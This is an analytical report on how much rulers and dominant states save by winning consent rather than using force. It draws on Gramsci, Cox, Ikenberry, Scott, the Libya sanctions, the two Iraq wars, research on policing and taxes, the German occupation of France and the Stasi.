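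For several years most states complied with the sanctions, including some, such as Egypt and Iran, that one might have expected to refuse. Libya's exports fell by 11 per cent in 1992 and 24 per cent in 1993. Legitimacy only partly explains why states complied. Hurd notes that the sponsors also put pressure on other governments, and that the sanctions required fairly little of them because oil was exempt.

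Libya accused the sponsors of breaking the standards they had cited, but did not deny the Council's authority. It complained that the Council had punished Libya before any court had heard the case, while still asking it for documents and witnesses. Libya also cited the Montreal Convention of 1971, a treaty on attacks against civil aircraft. Under the treaty, a state holding a suspect can either extradite him or submit the case to its own prosecutors, and disputes go first to arbitration and then to the International Court of Justice. Libya said it had investigated the suspects itself, and took the dispute to the Court. The United States and Britain had based their case on due process and could hardly ignore a court, so they appeared, and in 1998 they lost their challenge to its jurisdiction.

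Libya argued its case again every four months, when a committee of the Council reviewed the sanctions. It offered to hand over the suspects to the United Nations or the Court. It also publicised other countries' breaches of the sanctions but hid its own smuggling, because a foreign leader's flight to Tripoli made the sanctions look unjust, while smuggling would only have made Libya look dishonest. Muammar Qaddafi's dictatorship was an unlikely defender of international law, but in Hurd's account its sincerity did not matter, because other governments could use its arguments anyway.

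Support for the flight ban on Libya eroded slowly at first. Libya flew pilgrims to Mecca in 1995, and a few flights to Egypt followed in 1996. In 1997 the American State Department accused Niger and Nigeria of making unauthorised flights. Two Italian planes reportedly landed in April 1998. In June the Organization of African Unity declared that its members could ignore the ban from September, when planes from Sudan, Chad, Niger, Mali and the Central African Republic arrived for the anniversary of the Libyan revolution.

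The flights brought Libya little of material value, but they made the sanctions harder to maintain. To restore compliance, the sponsors would have had to press many governments one at a time. If they did nothing, large parts of the Council's membership would be openly ignoring its orders, which might weaken its orders in other crises. The United States sometimes overlooked a breach because pursuing it might have won Libya more sympathy. In August 1998 the United States and Britain accepted a trial before Scottish judges in the Netherlands. They had refused a similar proposal that Qaddafi made in 1994. The Council suspended the sanctions in April 1999 and ended them in 2003.

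The sponsors got their trial, and Libya gained years of delay and a written assurance that the investigation would not go beyond the two suspects.

Legitimacy may not have changed the sponsors' minds. Sanctions often weaken with age, as officials turn to other problems and public anger fades. Wong (2008), reviewing *After Anarchy*, was not quite convinced that Libya's arguments, rather than this attrition, had ended the sanctions. Hurd agrees that rising costs were decisive but thinks Libya's arguments drove them up. He points out that the governments that broke the ban did so publicly, which suggests that they expected to be able to justify it. That is plausible, but a comparison with similar sanctions whose target stayed silent would be better evidence. Some governments also had simpler motives. The Gambia reportedly sent its flight to thank Libya for paying the Gambia's overdue UN dues.

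But Hurd also writes that the African governments that defected first had little attachment to liberal principles, and that a legal excuse merely made siding with Libya less politically damaging. If so, they had probably never believed in the sanctions and had complied because breaking the ban would have hurt their standing with others, much as Hume's guards might obey an emperor because each expected the rest to obey. A ruler needs as little enforcement to secure this kind of obedience as to secure obedience from belief. But it can disappear faster, because each open violation makes the next one less embarrassing.

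### Measuring the saving without seeing the belief

A ruler can learn something about how much willing obedience saves it without knowing what people think. The saving is the difference between what it now spends on enforcement, which is in its accounts, and what the same level of obedience would cost if nobody obeyed willingly. To estimate that cost, the ruler could cut inspections in some randomly chosen districts and see whether people there began to break the rules. If they did not, it could safely make the same cut elsewhere and measure the saving in money.

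This experiment would not separate the effect of belief in legitimacy from the effects of habit, reputation and an exaggerated fear of getting caught. The distinction matters to a ruler who makes concessions to gain acceptance. If drivers stop at red lights for their own safety, a concession meant to win their respect for traffic law is wasted.

A better test would vary how the ruler behaves while keeping penalties, inspections and benefits the same. One tax office might explain its decisions and hear appeals while another did neither. If taxpayers at the first office cheated less, the ruler could work out how many extra inspections would achieve the same reduction and compare their cost with the cost of the explanations and appeals. This would show whether the first office's approach saved money, though it wouldn't prove that belief in the ruler's legitimacy was the reason.

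The benefits on Dahl and Lindblom's list would be harder to measure. An auditor can count unpaid taxes but not the warnings that officials were too frightened to give. The ruler might compare organisations by their results, such as how often two intelligence services predicted events correctly, though the services would also differ in many other ways.

Short experiments would also tend to mislead, because habits can outlast the beliefs that formed them. Hurd's claim is about the long run, so testing it would take years of records on both obedience and spending. For example, compliance with the sanctions on Libya was good in 1994, four years before the sanctions' sponsors gave way.

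## What must a dominant power give up to win consent?

The sanctions on Libya exempted oil, a concession to the European countries that needed it. Antonio Gramsci, an Italian Marxist, thought that any group leading others has to make such concessions, but that it would not give up what kept it in power.

Gramsci led the Italian Communist Party until Mussolini's police arrested him in 1926, and he wrote his notebooks in prison between 1929 and 1935. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Antonio Gramsci*, he was studying the conditions for revolution in countries whose governments had won some popular consent. He used "hegemony" for the "intellectual and moral leadership" through which a ruling class established itself across society.

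### Force and consent

In *Selections from the Prison Notebooks*, Gramsci compared power to Machiavelli's centaur, whose animal and human halves stood for force and consent. In a parliamentary country, force and consent normally balance each other, and the government tries to make its use of force look like the will of the majority.

A ruling group needs institutions to produce this consent. The rulers of Renaissance Italy had no cultural organisation of their own, so they relied on the Church. Modern governments point to newspapers and associations as proof of public support, and Gramsci noted that their number is artificially increased in some situations.

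He placed corruption between force and consent. When a ruling group is struggling to lead and finds force too risky, it can buy off its opponents' leaders, which leaves their followers in disarray. Buying off the leaders is probably cheaper than giving the followers what they want, but it gives the followers no reason to believe in the government.

### Concessions and their limit

Gramsci argued that a group seeking hegemony has to take account of other groups' interests and make economic sacrifices for them. These sacrifices "cannot touch the essential", by which he meant the dominant group's control over the decisive part of the economy.

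Gramsci's main example was the Jacobins, the radical party that governed France in 1793 and 1794. In his account, they pushed the French middle class into accepting far more than it wanted, including a land policy that favoured the peasants. In July 1793, for instance, they abolished the remaining feudal dues without compensation. Most of rural France then accepted leadership from Paris. He thought that without this policy Paris would have faced peasant risings like the royalist revolt in the Vendée, in western France.

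The Jacobins were less generous to the workers of Paris. They kept a 1791 law that banned workers' associations, and they capped wages as well as food prices. The disappointed workers who had fought for them gradually stopped supporting them, and in July 1794 opponents overthrew the Jacobins. Gramsci concluded that the revolution had reached the limit of what a middle-class party would concede. But the Jacobins also sent many of their opponents to the guillotine, so some of the obedience they received surely came from fear.

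The moderates who led Italian unification in the nineteenth century would not even hint at land reform. They waited for the monarchy of Piedmont to extend its rule over the peninsula, and the new Italian state never had much popular support. Landowners in the Po valley made a smaller concession. They alternated sharecropping with leasing, which let them choose favoured sharecroppers as allies and kept the farm workers from forming a single class.

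Gramsci's limit can be put in terms of the earlier model, in which each unit of belief in a rule (m) saves the ruler 50,000 on checks. Suppose the ruler could make three concessions, in this order:

| Concession | Cost to the ruler | Rise in m | Saving on checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 500,000 | 40 | 2,000,000 |
| Second | 1,500,000 | 40 | 2,000,000 |
| Third | 3,000,000 | 20 | 1,000,000 |

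The ruler would make the first two concessions, paying 2,000,000 to save 4,000,000, and refuse the third. An interest is essential in Gramsci's sense if the ruler would lose its position by giving it up, a loss that no saving on checks could make up for.

Gramsci's claim that concessions leave a ruling class's essential interests intact risks being circular. If the class grants workers the vote or a pension, a Gramscian can always say afterwards that the concession did not touch anything essential. The claim can be tested only if someone names the essential interests in advance, which Gramsci partly did by identifying them with control over production.

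Gramsci also wrote that a ruling group can use force against enemies, but not against people it hopes to absorb quickly and whose "good will" and enthusiasm it needs. A group that only needs the rest of society to stay quiet therefore has less reason to make concessions than one that needs soldiers, voters or partners.

### Hegemony between states

Gramsci wrote mainly about classes within a country. The Canadian scholar Robert Cox applied Gramsci's ideas to world order in a 1983 essay, later published in Spanish as *Gramsci, hegemonía y relaciones internacionales* (2016). Cox said that a state becomes hegemonic by founding and protecting an order that most other states find compatible with their interests. He called it "domination" when one state simply controls others.

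By this standard, Cox thought Britain was hegemonic from about 1845 to 1875, and the United States from about 1945 to 1965. Free trade and the gold standard suited Britain, the leading economy of its day, but they were general doctrines that any country could adopt. Britain could use its sea power to make weaker countries obey the rules of the market.

Cox argued that international organisations help to maintain hegemony. Their rules make it easier for the leading economic interests to expand, and their approval or disapproval affects whether a policy looks legitimate. The leading state usually proposes the rules, after consulting the second-ranking powers and securing their support. The rules also allow exceptions for countries in difficulty. The monetary system agreed at Bretton Woods in 1944 gave governments more room to fight unemployment than the gold standard had, provided their policies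 stayed consistent with a liberal world economy. This suggests that Washington was willing to negotiate on everything except openness.

International organisations also absorb opposition. Cox compared hegemony to a pillow that takes the blows until the attacker finds it comfortable. Talented people from poor countries join the organisations hoping to change them and end up working within their limits. Organisations can absorb ideas in the same way. "Self-reliance" began as a demand by poor countries for development independent of the world economy. International agencies then used the term for small welfare programmes that helped rural people support themselves and discouraged them from moving to the cities. A dominant state can meet part of a demand this way while giving up little, though people who wanted all of it may notice the difference.

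### Winning over foreign elites

Ikenberry and Kupchan (1990), in *Socialization and hegemonic power*, made a related, non-Marxist argument. They held that a dominant state can change foreign leaders' beliefs as well as their material incentives. They proposed three hypotheses about this process, which they called "socialization". First, it happens mainly after wars and political crises, when ruling coalitions have broken up and governments have lost legitimacy at home. Second, it depends on elites accepting the dominant state's ideals, whatever the wider public thinks. Third, it usually follows the use of coercive power. Material incentives start the process, but leaders later act in ways that incentives alone cannot explain.

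They examined these hypotheses in American diplomacy after both world wars and in British rule over India and Egypt. The American experience after 1918 fits the hypothesis about elites. Enormous crowds cheered President Woodrow Wilson in Europe, but the British and French leaders did not share his ideas about the peace, and his popularity gave him little power over them.

Relations between the United States and Britain after 1945 show how the process might succeed. Britain was nearly bankrupt, and the Americans wanted to open the system of trade preferences it had built around its empire. In December 1945 Washington agreed to lend Britain $3.75 billion at 2 per cent interest. In return, Britain had to let foreign holders of sterling exchange it freely for dollars within a year of the loan taking effect. When Britain allowed this in July 1947, holders rushed to sell their sterling, and after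 about five weeks Britain had to suspend the right to exchange it.

The United States then stopped pressing for quick results. From 1948 it gave Western Europe about $13 billion under the Marshall Plan, and it let European governments discriminate against American goods while their economies recovered. Britain and its neighbours made their currencies broadly convertible at the end of 1958, years after the aid ended. By then British governments of both parties supported fairly open trade with full employment at home, and Washington had come to accept that combination.

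This sequence fits all three hypotheses, because a war had upset the old order, ministers and officials made the decisions, and the money came first. But it doesn't prove that British leaders had changed their beliefs. Britain also had more to gain from convertibility as its economy recovered, and it still depended on American military protection. If incentives come first, it is hard to tell when belief has replaced them, because a dominant state rarely withdraws all its incentives at once.

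If the hypothesis about elites is right, though, a dominant state may have to give up fairly little to win other states' consent. It needs to persuade only a few thousand ministers, officials and business leaders, who then have to justify the policy to their own people.

### Accepting limits after a victory

In *After Victory* (2001), Ikenberry asked why a state that has just won a great war would accept limits on its power. The victor could dominate the losers and its weaker allies, or it could withdraw. But it knows its advantage will probably shrink. By accepting rules and institutions while it is strong, it gives up some immediate gains in return for other states' agreement to an order that may still favour it when it is weaker. It also spends less on making them comply.

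Ikenberry's *Power and liberal order* (2005) described the American order after 1945 as two bargains. The United States gave its allies military protection and access to its markets in return for diplomatic and economic support. The allies also accepted American leadership, and in exchange the United States agreed to follow common rules and consult them. Foreign governments could see how Washington made policy and could lobby its officials, which Ikenberry called "voice opportunities". Deudney and Ikenberry called American hegemony "penetrated and reciprocal" for much the same reason.

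The second bargain was much stronger in Western Europe than in East Asia. In Europe the United States wanted to unite countries that had recently fought each other, contain communism and support centrist democracies. Ikenberry argues that it could not do all this by force, so it joined an alliance with many members and accepted some limits on its freedom. It was even more dominant in East Asia but wanted less from the region, so it made separate agreements with each country and kept more freedom. East Asia also lacked a group of similarly sized states to form such an alliance.

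This comparison suggests that how much a dominant state must give up to win consent depends on how much it needs from others. This could matter a great deal to a state with a decisive AI lead.

When the United States deals with countries one at a time, it can use its full bargaining power and usually wins, but it has to negotiate every time. It had not brought its main NATO partners into the Iraq war, so during the occupation it had no ready supply of trained allied troops and had to keep persuading individual governments to leave their soldiers there.

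In her 2009 article *Legitimacy, Hypocrisy, and the Social Structure of Unipolarity*, the political scientist Martha Finnemore explained why legitimacy necessarily limits a dominant state. Only other states can accept its power as legitimate, so when it seeks their acceptance, it gives them some control over how it uses that power. In early 2003, for example, the United States and Britain sought a further Security Council resolution on Iraq. This gave France and other members a chance to refuse, and the invasion that followed looked less legitimate than it might have if nobody had asked. Finnemore added that institutions develop rules and habits that even their founder struggles to control.

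### What the price consists of

What a ruler gives up for legitimacy, R in the model, includes obeying rules that sometimes go against it. In March 2002 the administration of George W. Bush imposed tariffs of up to 30 per cent on imported steel. The World Trade Organization ruled against them in November 2003, and Bush lifted them the next month. The European Union had threatened tariffs of its own, which may have influenced him more than respect for the ruling. But the ruling gave the Europeans the right to retaliate. By joining the organisation, the United States had made it more expensive for itself to break the rules.

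A ruler also has to give others a voice, though this can mean giving up less power than it seems to. The most important decisions of the International Monetary Fund require 85 per cent of the votes, and the United States holds about 16.5 per cent, so nearly 200 members have a say but none of these decisions can pass without American agreement. Allies who expect a hearing are also more likely to warn the ruler about a bad policy, though they will presumably stop if it never changes course in response.

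The largest sacrifice may be the gains that a dominant power could have taken but did not. In 1945, the United States could have used its strength to demand permanent trade advantages from each ally separately. Because such forgone gains never appear in a budget, a new government can easily underestimate how much its predecessors gave up for consent, or decide that they were foolish to do so.

Finally, the ruler has to be seen keeping to its own principles and must explain itself when it breaks them. Finnemore thought that obvious and unlimited hypocrisy destroys legitimacy, but that some hypocrisy helps a dominant state reconcile its ideals with its interests. Secret breaches therefore damage legitimacy less than open ones until someone exposes them. Changing the principles is difficult too. The Bush administration tried to recast the American order along neoconservative lines and generally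 failed, according to *Notes on Hegemony and Symbolic Capital* (2012), a post on the world politics blog Duck of Minerva.

These concessions affect one another. A state that gives others a forum also gives them a place to complain about its inconsistency, as Libya did at the Security Council.

### Consent as a performance

James Scott, an American political scientist and anthropologist, doubted that subordinate people consent as often as they appear to. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), he distinguished what they say in front of the powerful from what they say among themselves. A tenant who bows to his landlord may mock him to other tenants. The landlord doesn't hear the mockery, so a historian who relies on the landlord's papers won't find it there.

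Scott lived in a rice-growing village in Malaysia in the late 1970s. The peasants resented an official Islamic tithe because the authorities collected it unfairly and the village's poor never saw any of the money. Instead of rioting or petitioning, they understated their harvests, handed over damp or dirty grain, and paid only about 15 per cent of what they owed. An official looking for unrest would have found none, even though the state was losing most of the tithe.

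This is a serious problem for anyone who infers consent from a lack of protest. Gramscians can reply that hidden resentment in one village does not show that people everywhere are pretending, and that people can resent particular landlords or taxes while accepting the wider order as natural. Scott thought people were more likely to see their position as unavoidable than as just, though he doubted that even this was common. For a ruler, the practical test is what people do when nobody is checking. The tithe had almost no legitimacy by that test. Pretended consent saved the state the cost of putting down riots, but not of inspecting harvests.

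The Indian historian Ranajit Guha argued in *Dominance without Hegemony* (1997) that British rule in India lacked hegemony because it relied more on coercion than on persuasion. He thought every dominant group uses both, and has hegemony only where persuasion outweighs coercion. The British held large parts of India for nearly two centuries, so if Guha is right, a foreign power can rule for a long time without winning general consent.

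Gramsci's explanation for such cases was that a foreign army could hold down a nation only because the nation's society was in disarray and most of its people were passive. Once people organised politically, they could force the army to spread across the country and lose much of its strength. Until then, their disunity saved the occupier money, much as their consent would have.

Guha's view is also compatible with Ikenberry and Kupchan's use of India as a case of socialisation. The British may have won over some of the Indian officials and professionals whose help they needed, and relied on force with everyone else. This would have taken much less than winning over the whole population. It would also have been risky, because educated Indians could use British ideas about law and representation against British rule, and some did.

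### Did the United States really restrain itself?

The American political scientist Randall Schweller, reviewing *After Victory* in 2001, doubted that restraint explains the order after 1945. The Soviet Union threatened Western Europe and Japan, and only the United States could protect them, so they had good reason to follow it whether or not it limited itself. The order's institutions were also too weak to stop the United States from doing what it really wanted.

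Ikenberry's own account supports part of Schweller's argument. He writes that even in Europe "the actual restraints on American policy were minimal". His comparison of Europe with East Asia also supports Schweller, because Japan and South Korea remained allies even though the United States bound itself less there. Protection and access to American markets seem to have been enough to keep them, which in this report's terms is mostly self-interest.

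One reply is that the alliances outlasted the Soviet Union. If only fear of Moscow had held them together, they should have weakened quickly after 1991, but NATO took in new members instead. This is some evidence that institutions and habits mattered, though countries near Russia still had reason to be afraid. Small limits on the dominant power may also have been enough to win consent, which would suit a self-interested state. But the less it gave up, the harder it is to believe that allies followed it because of those limits and not for protection.

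Marxists raised a different objection, that Cox gave ideas too much importance. Burnham (1991), in *Neo-Gramscian Hegemony and the International Order*, accused Cox's school of repeating "the errors of Weberian pluralism". He wanted to begin with the relation between capital and labour, to avoid exaggerating the influence of ideology. If he is right, Cox's followers may be attributing obedience to belief when it comes from people's need for wages or a country's need for loans.

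In his 1983 essay, Cox says that coercion always lies behind hegemony, and he treats world hegemony as the outward expansion of a social class that already leads its own country. The charge that he forgot class and force is therefore too strong a reading of the essay. But he gives no way of measuring how much obedience each produces. Worth (2010), in *Recasting Gramsci in international politics*, also points out that many studies in this tradition describe how elites built support for the American-led order from above but say little about how ordinary people came to consent. Without that evidence, it is hard to know whether the order rests on broad belief or on agreement among a fairly small number of people.

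### Cheap consent

Gramscians and Hurd both expect ruling by consent to take fewer resources than ruling by force, but Hurd separates belief from self-interest. Gramsci combines the two. In his account, workers may consent because their wages have risen, because they think that what is good for their employers is good for the country, or because they have stopped imagining any alternative. If they consent because of a wage rise, the ruler may have to raise wages again to keep their consent.

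Gramscians also ask whom the arrangement benefits, which Hurd's definition leaves open. They argue that people often consent to an order that serves them worse than some alternative would, because schools, churches and newspapers present the dominant group's interests as everyone's. To show this, they need an account of people's real interests, which those people may reject. Their point about cost does not depend on that account. The concessions a ruler must make to win consent depend on what people ask for, and those who regard their position as natural ask for little. In the model, teaching people to expect less lowers R without lowering m, and anything that made such teaching cheaper, including mass persuasion by AI, would reduce the need for real concessions.

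## What does history show about the cost of ruling with and without legitimacy?

Neither Gramsci nor Hurd quantified what a ruler saves by winning consent. An ideal test would compare two rulers who differed only in whether their subjects accepted them. No such pair exists, so the evidence comes from rougher comparisons: two American wars against Iraq, research on policing and taxes, a wartime occupation and a secret police force.

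### Two wars against Iraq

Iraq occupied Kuwait in August 1990. The UN Security Council authorised force that November, and early in 1991 a US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out in a 43-day war. In March 2003 the United States invaded Iraq without the Council's authorisation. If authorisation makes other states more willing to help, they should have paid a larger share of the cost of the 1991 war than of the 2003 war.

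Allied governments gave $53.7 billion towards the 1991 Gulf War, or 88 per cent of its estimated cost of $61.1 billion, according to Diefenderfer and Howard's *How to Fund a War* (2011). Both had worked on the war's funding at the White House budget office. American officials visited the allies to collect the money, an effort that some of the officials jokingly called "Operation Tin Cup".

These figures are uncertain and cover only "incremental" costs, the spending the war added to the ordinary cost of keeping an army. *Putting a Price Tag on War Proves to Be a Battle* (Los Angeles Times, 1991) reported that the Congressional Budget Office thought the war had cost only $40 billion, which would have left Washington with a profit. Some contributions came as fuel, trucks or transport, and American officials had to guess what many of them were worth. But allies gave about $48.1 billion in cash,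 which alone covered 79 per cent of the higher estimate.

The breakdown comes from GAO's *Operations Desert Shield/Storm* (1992), an audit by the General Accounting Office, which checks federal spending for Congress.

| Contributor | Paid to the United States | Main stake in the war |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | $16.8 billion | Iraqi troops near its border |
| Kuwait | $16.1 billion | Its own liberation |
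| Japan | $10.0 billion | Oil from the Gulf |
| Germany | $6.5 billion | Oil from the Gulf |
| United Arab Emirates | $4.1 billion | Security against Iraq |
| Others | $0.3 billion | Various |

In the second war, the United States instead paid some of its partners' costs. By 2007 it had spent about $1.5 billion to transport, feed and equip other countries' troops in Iraq, as Christoff (2007) reported in *Stabilizing and Rebuilding Iraq*. About two-thirds of this supported a division under Polish command. Partner countries then had 12,600 troops in Iraq, alongside 145,000 Americans. Britain, the largest partner, paid its own costs, and a British public inquiry later put the direct cost at £9.2 billion or more.

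Other governments had pledged $16.4 billion to rebuild Iraq by October 2007, about two-thirds of it in loans, according to GAO's *Rebuilding Iraq* (2007). Congress had by then provided nearly $400 billion for American efforts there, according to Christoff's *Securing, Stabilizing, and Rebuilding Iraq* (2007).

The Iraq War lasted much longer than the Gulf War, which explains most of the difference in total cost. The Congressional Research Service's *Costs of Major U.S. Wars* puts the Gulf War at $102 billion in 2011 prices and the Iraq War at $784 billion by 2010, though the later figure uses a broader definition. But length doesn't explain why allies paid so little from the start. The House Budget Committee Democratic Staff (2006) counted $53.5 billion for preparing the invasion and for fiscal year 2003, close to the whole cost of the Gulf War before adjusting for inflation. Baghdad fell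 after three weeks of fighting, yet no group of allies repaid most of that year's spending.

The length of a war is also connected to its legitimacy. The Security Council had authorised force to free Kuwait, and in *A World Transformed* (1998) George H. W. Bush and his adviser Brent Scowcroft cited the limits of that mandate as one reason for not occupying Iraq. Legitimacy required, among other things, leaving Saddam Hussein in power. This also kept the war short, so in this case the restraint that won acceptance may have saved money.

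A more serious problem for the comparison is that the payers had their own interests in the war. Kuwait was paying to get its country back, and Saudi Arabia to keep Iraq's army off its territory. The three Gulf states gave 69 per cent of the money and would probably have given much of it without a UN vote. If so, authorisation could have brought in at most roughly the $16.5 billion from Japan and Germany, or 27 per cent of the war's cost. Even these two pledged only under strong American pressure, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Keeping an Eye on the Allies*. Diefenderfer and Howard recall that their committee calculated what each ally stood to gain from the war, as one would when billing for a service.

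Japan still relied on Gulf oil in 2003, and both countries still relied on American protection. But Iraq was not occupying an oil exporter then, so their stake was smaller. Governments may have both voted for the first war and paid for it because Iraq had frightened them. In that case, the Council's approval would have reflected their willingness to pay without causing it.

Turkey is a closer test. In 1991 it let American aircraft bomb Iraq from its bases. In early 2003 Washington offered it about $6 billion in grants, with larger loans, for permission to invade Iraq from Turkish soil. On 1 March the Turkish parliament voted 264 to 250 in favour, but 19 members abstained and the motion fell just short of the majority it needed. President Ahmet Necdet Sezer had argued that the deployment lacked international legitimacy without a new UN resolution. Most Turks opposed the war, and many feared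 that it would produce a Kurdish state, so UN authorisation might not have removed their objections. But the motion would have passed if authorisation had changed only a few votes. Because it failed, the Americans had to do without a northern front, despite the money they had offered.

Authorisation did less when it came late. In October 2003, after the invasion of Iraq, the Council authorised the multinational force already there. The number of troops from partner countries still fell from 24,000 that December to 12,600 in May 2007. American officials attributed the decline to completed missions, politics at home and worsening violence, which the late approval evidently did not outweigh.

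### Fair treatment by the police

States are few and their wars differ in many ways, so research on individuals allows better comparisons. Tom Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the study that Franck quoted, draws on telephone interviews with 1,575 Chicago residents in 1984, about half of whom he interviewed again a year later. He asked how often they broke six everyday laws, such as those against littering, speeding and shoplifting. He also asked whether they felt obliged to obey the law, how far they supported the police and courts, and whether they expected to be caught.

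People who thought the authorities legitimate reported breaking the law less often, even after Tyler controlled for fear of punishment, though their own moral views predicted their behaviour better. Tyler also found that authorities seemed more legitimate when people thought officials listened to them, treated them politely and decided without bias. This procedural justice mattered a great deal, even to people who disliked the outcome. If Tyler is right, a ruler can win some acceptance without sharing wealth or power, for example by having police officers explain the speeding tickets they issue.

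But Tyler relied on self-reports. Respondents who want to seem respectable may claim both to respect the police and never to litter, which would create a correlation even if respect for the police had no effect on littering.

*Legitimacy in Policing* (Lorraine Mazerolle and colleagues, 2013) combined evaluations of police programmes that aimed to treat people more fairly or otherwise increase legitimacy. It found an odds ratio of 1.62 for compliance and cooperation. If half of people would comply without the programmes, about 62 per cent would comply with them. The plausible range was 1.13 to 2.32, or 53 to 70 per cent in the same example. The estimated effect on legitimacy itself was similar in size but so imprecise that it could have been zero. Many of the outcomes were again survey answers. After reviewing this literature in 2017, the criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep concluded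 that researchers had not yet shown that fairer treatment causes people to obey the law.

Randomised trials have had mixed results. In Queensland, Australia, police gave drivers at randomly chosen breath-test roadblocks a short, courteous explanation, and these drivers thought better of the police than other drivers did. But only about 13 per cent of drivers returned the questionnaire. When researchers repeated the trial in Scotland, drivers' opinions of the police got slightly worse.

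The most useful trial for judging what legitimacy saves a ruler is by David Weisburd and colleagues (2022), who measured crime as well as opinions on 120 high-crime street segments in three American cities. They randomly assigned some officers to a week of training in procedural justice and compared the places they patrolled with places patrolled by officers without it. The trained officers made over 60 per cent fewer arrests, and reported crime was 14 per cent lower than in the comparison areas. Arrests take up officers, cells and courts, so this looks like a saving. But residents in the two groups of places did not differ significantly in how legitimate they thought the police were. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that restraint can save money, but weak evidence that it does so by making people see the police as more legitimate. The trained officers may instead have caused less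 friction or simply done their work better.

### Taxpayers who watch one another

In *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), Margaret Levi assumed that rulers want as much revenue as they can get. She argued that they collect more when taxpayers trust both the ruler and one another to keep their side of the bargain. She called this "quasi-voluntary" compliance because taxpayers choose to pay, but the state can still punish those it catches cheating.

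Levi's condition makes the monitoring saving less secure than in the earlier model, where each person's conviction was fixed. Suppose a taxpayer's conviction is 80 when she expects everyone else to pay, and falls in proportion as she expects fewer to. With the earlier figures, checking 2 per cent of people is enough only if she is certain that everybody pays. The slightest doubt makes her cheat, which gives others reason to doubt too. If the ruler checks 5 per cent, honest taxpayers keep paying as long as they expect at least 62.5 per cent of the others to. The additional checks protect the belief that others pay from rumours and scandals. Checking 5 per cent costs 2,500,000, so the ruler saves 2,500,000 compared with a population that has no conviction, instead of 4,000,000.

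Levi's Australian case shows how such a loss of confidence might begin. In the 1970s courts tolerated schemes that wealthy people used to avoid tax, while employers deducted wage earners' tax from their pay. As the schemes became widely known, more people looked for ways to avoid paying. The government made the most notorious kind of scheme a crime in 1980 and later passed a law to recover the lost tax. In Levi's account, punishing the rich avoiders was also meant to reassure everyone else.

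She also compared England with France. English kings were weaker relative to their parliaments and had to give up more control over taxes, but this later enabled them to collect more. Peter Mathias and Patrick O'Brien (1976) estimated that Britain in the late eighteenth century took roughly twice the share of national income in taxes that France did. Parliament's consent was probably only part of the reason, since Britain also did more checking. In *The Sinews of Power* (1989), the historian John Brewer showed that it had an unusually capable tax bureaucracy, with nearly 5,000 excise officers by 1783.

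Modern tax records suggest that willingness to pay tax has limits even in countries with high trust. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), Henrik Kleven and colleagues studied audits of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The taxpayers hid almost none of the income that employers and banks reported to the tax office, but a substantial part of the income that only they reported. The pattern is similar in the United States, where the Internal Revenue Service estimates that people fail to report about 1 per cent of wages, from which employers withhold tax, and about 55 per cent of income for which it gets little or no outside information.

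These figures suggest that record-keeping explains most of the honesty about wages. But Americans still report nearly half of the income they could most easily hide, even though the tax service audits fewer than one return in a hundred and the usual penalties are smaller than the tax owed. A taxpayer who followed the simple deterrence model would report hardly any of that income. Some people overestimate the chance of an audit or dislike the risk. Others probably pay because they think they should, as Levi would expect.

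### What Germany took from Western Europe

However, Germany profited from countries it conquered in the Second World War. In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), the political scientist Peter Liberman examined whether an invader could exploit an industrial society whose people did not want it there. He estimated that Germany took an average of about 30 per cent of pre-war national income each year from France, and more than 40 per cent from Belgium, the Netherlands and Norway. Filippo Occhino, Kim Oosterlinck and Eugene White (2008) calculated that France's payments exceeded a third of its output in both 1941 and 1942, and half in 1943.

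In 1943 Britain, whose people largely supported the war, was spending about as large a share of its output on its own forces as occupied France was giving to Germany. Comparing shares somewhat overstates Germany's success, because France's economy had shrunk by about two-fifths since 1938 while Britain's had grown. Part of France's decline came from the seizure of workers and materials and from the Allied blockade, and part may have come from people who saw no reason to work hard for the occupier.

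Germany needed few people of its own to run this system. In mid-1942 it had fewer than 3,000 police in occupied France. Werner Best, a senior SS lawyer, compared occupation governments in 1941 and counted one German official for about every 15,000 people in France and every 43,000 in Denmark, where the Danish government was still in office. In the Czech lands, where Germans intervened far more closely, he counted one for every 790. The large German army in France also discouraged revolt, but it was mainly there to fight Britain, so only part of its cost was a cost of the occupation.

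Liberman attributed the low cost to the nature of industrial societies. They produce a large surplus, and a conqueror can easily threaten what their people live on. City dwellers need wages, ration cards, coal and trains, all of which an occupier can cut off. A factory owner who refuses German orders may lose his materials to a competitor, and his workers may lose their jobs. Resistance benefits the whole nation, but the danger falls on those who resist. In October 1941 the Germans shot 98 hostages after two officers were killed in Nantes and Bordeaux. In terms of the earlier model, the occupiers rarely checked but imposed extremely severe penalties.

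Liberman thought that conquest is profitable only if the conqueror is ruthless enough for people to believe its threats. When France and Belgium occupied Germany's Ruhr district in 1923 to collect coal, the German government paid miners and firms not to cooperate, and deliveries nearly stopped. Deliveries recovered after the government ran out of money and ended its support that September. The French were less brutal than the Nazis would be, but the miners could also afford to refuse while the government was paying them.

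The Germans used the French government's legitimacy to help them rule France. In July 1940 the French parliament had given full powers to Marshal Philippe Pétain by 569 votes to 80, so officials who would have hated taking orders from a German could tell themselves that they were obeying a French government. In July 1942 French police arrested some 13,000 Jews in Paris and its suburbs for deportation. There was only about one German police officer for every 13,000 inhabitants, but France had about 100,000 police and gendarmes, and including them brought the ratio to about one for every 400.

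This borrowed authority weakened as Germany demanded more. When Vichy began conscripting men to work in German factories in 1943, hundreds of thousands went, but many others hid, and some joined the resistance. The payments still peaked that year. Allied armies ended the occupation in 1944, so nobody can say whether resentment would eventually have made it unprofitable. Liberman's evidence refutes the claim that force is always expensive, but it is only modest evidence against Hurd, who was comparing long-run costs.

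### The labour bill of the Stasi

East Germany's rulers stayed in power much longer, but they used far more labour to do so. In October 1989 the Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, employed 91,015 people full time in a country of about 16.4 million, or one for every 180 inhabitants. The German historian Jens Gieseke gives comparable figures of one for every 595 in the Soviet Union, 867 in Czechoslovakia and 1,574 in Poland. The Stasi also had about 189,000 informers, which brought the total to about one in every 59 East Germans.

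Some of the Stasi's staff were bodyguards, passport officers or foreign spies, and did not watch the population. But most surveillance took human work. Officers steamed open letters, transcribed telephone calls, met informers in borrowed flats and typed up what they heard. They left behind about 111 kilometres of files. By the end, the full-time staff had roughly doubled since 1971, though the population had fallen slightly. The Stasi employed about one worker in a hundred, and the state lost whatever else those people could have produced.

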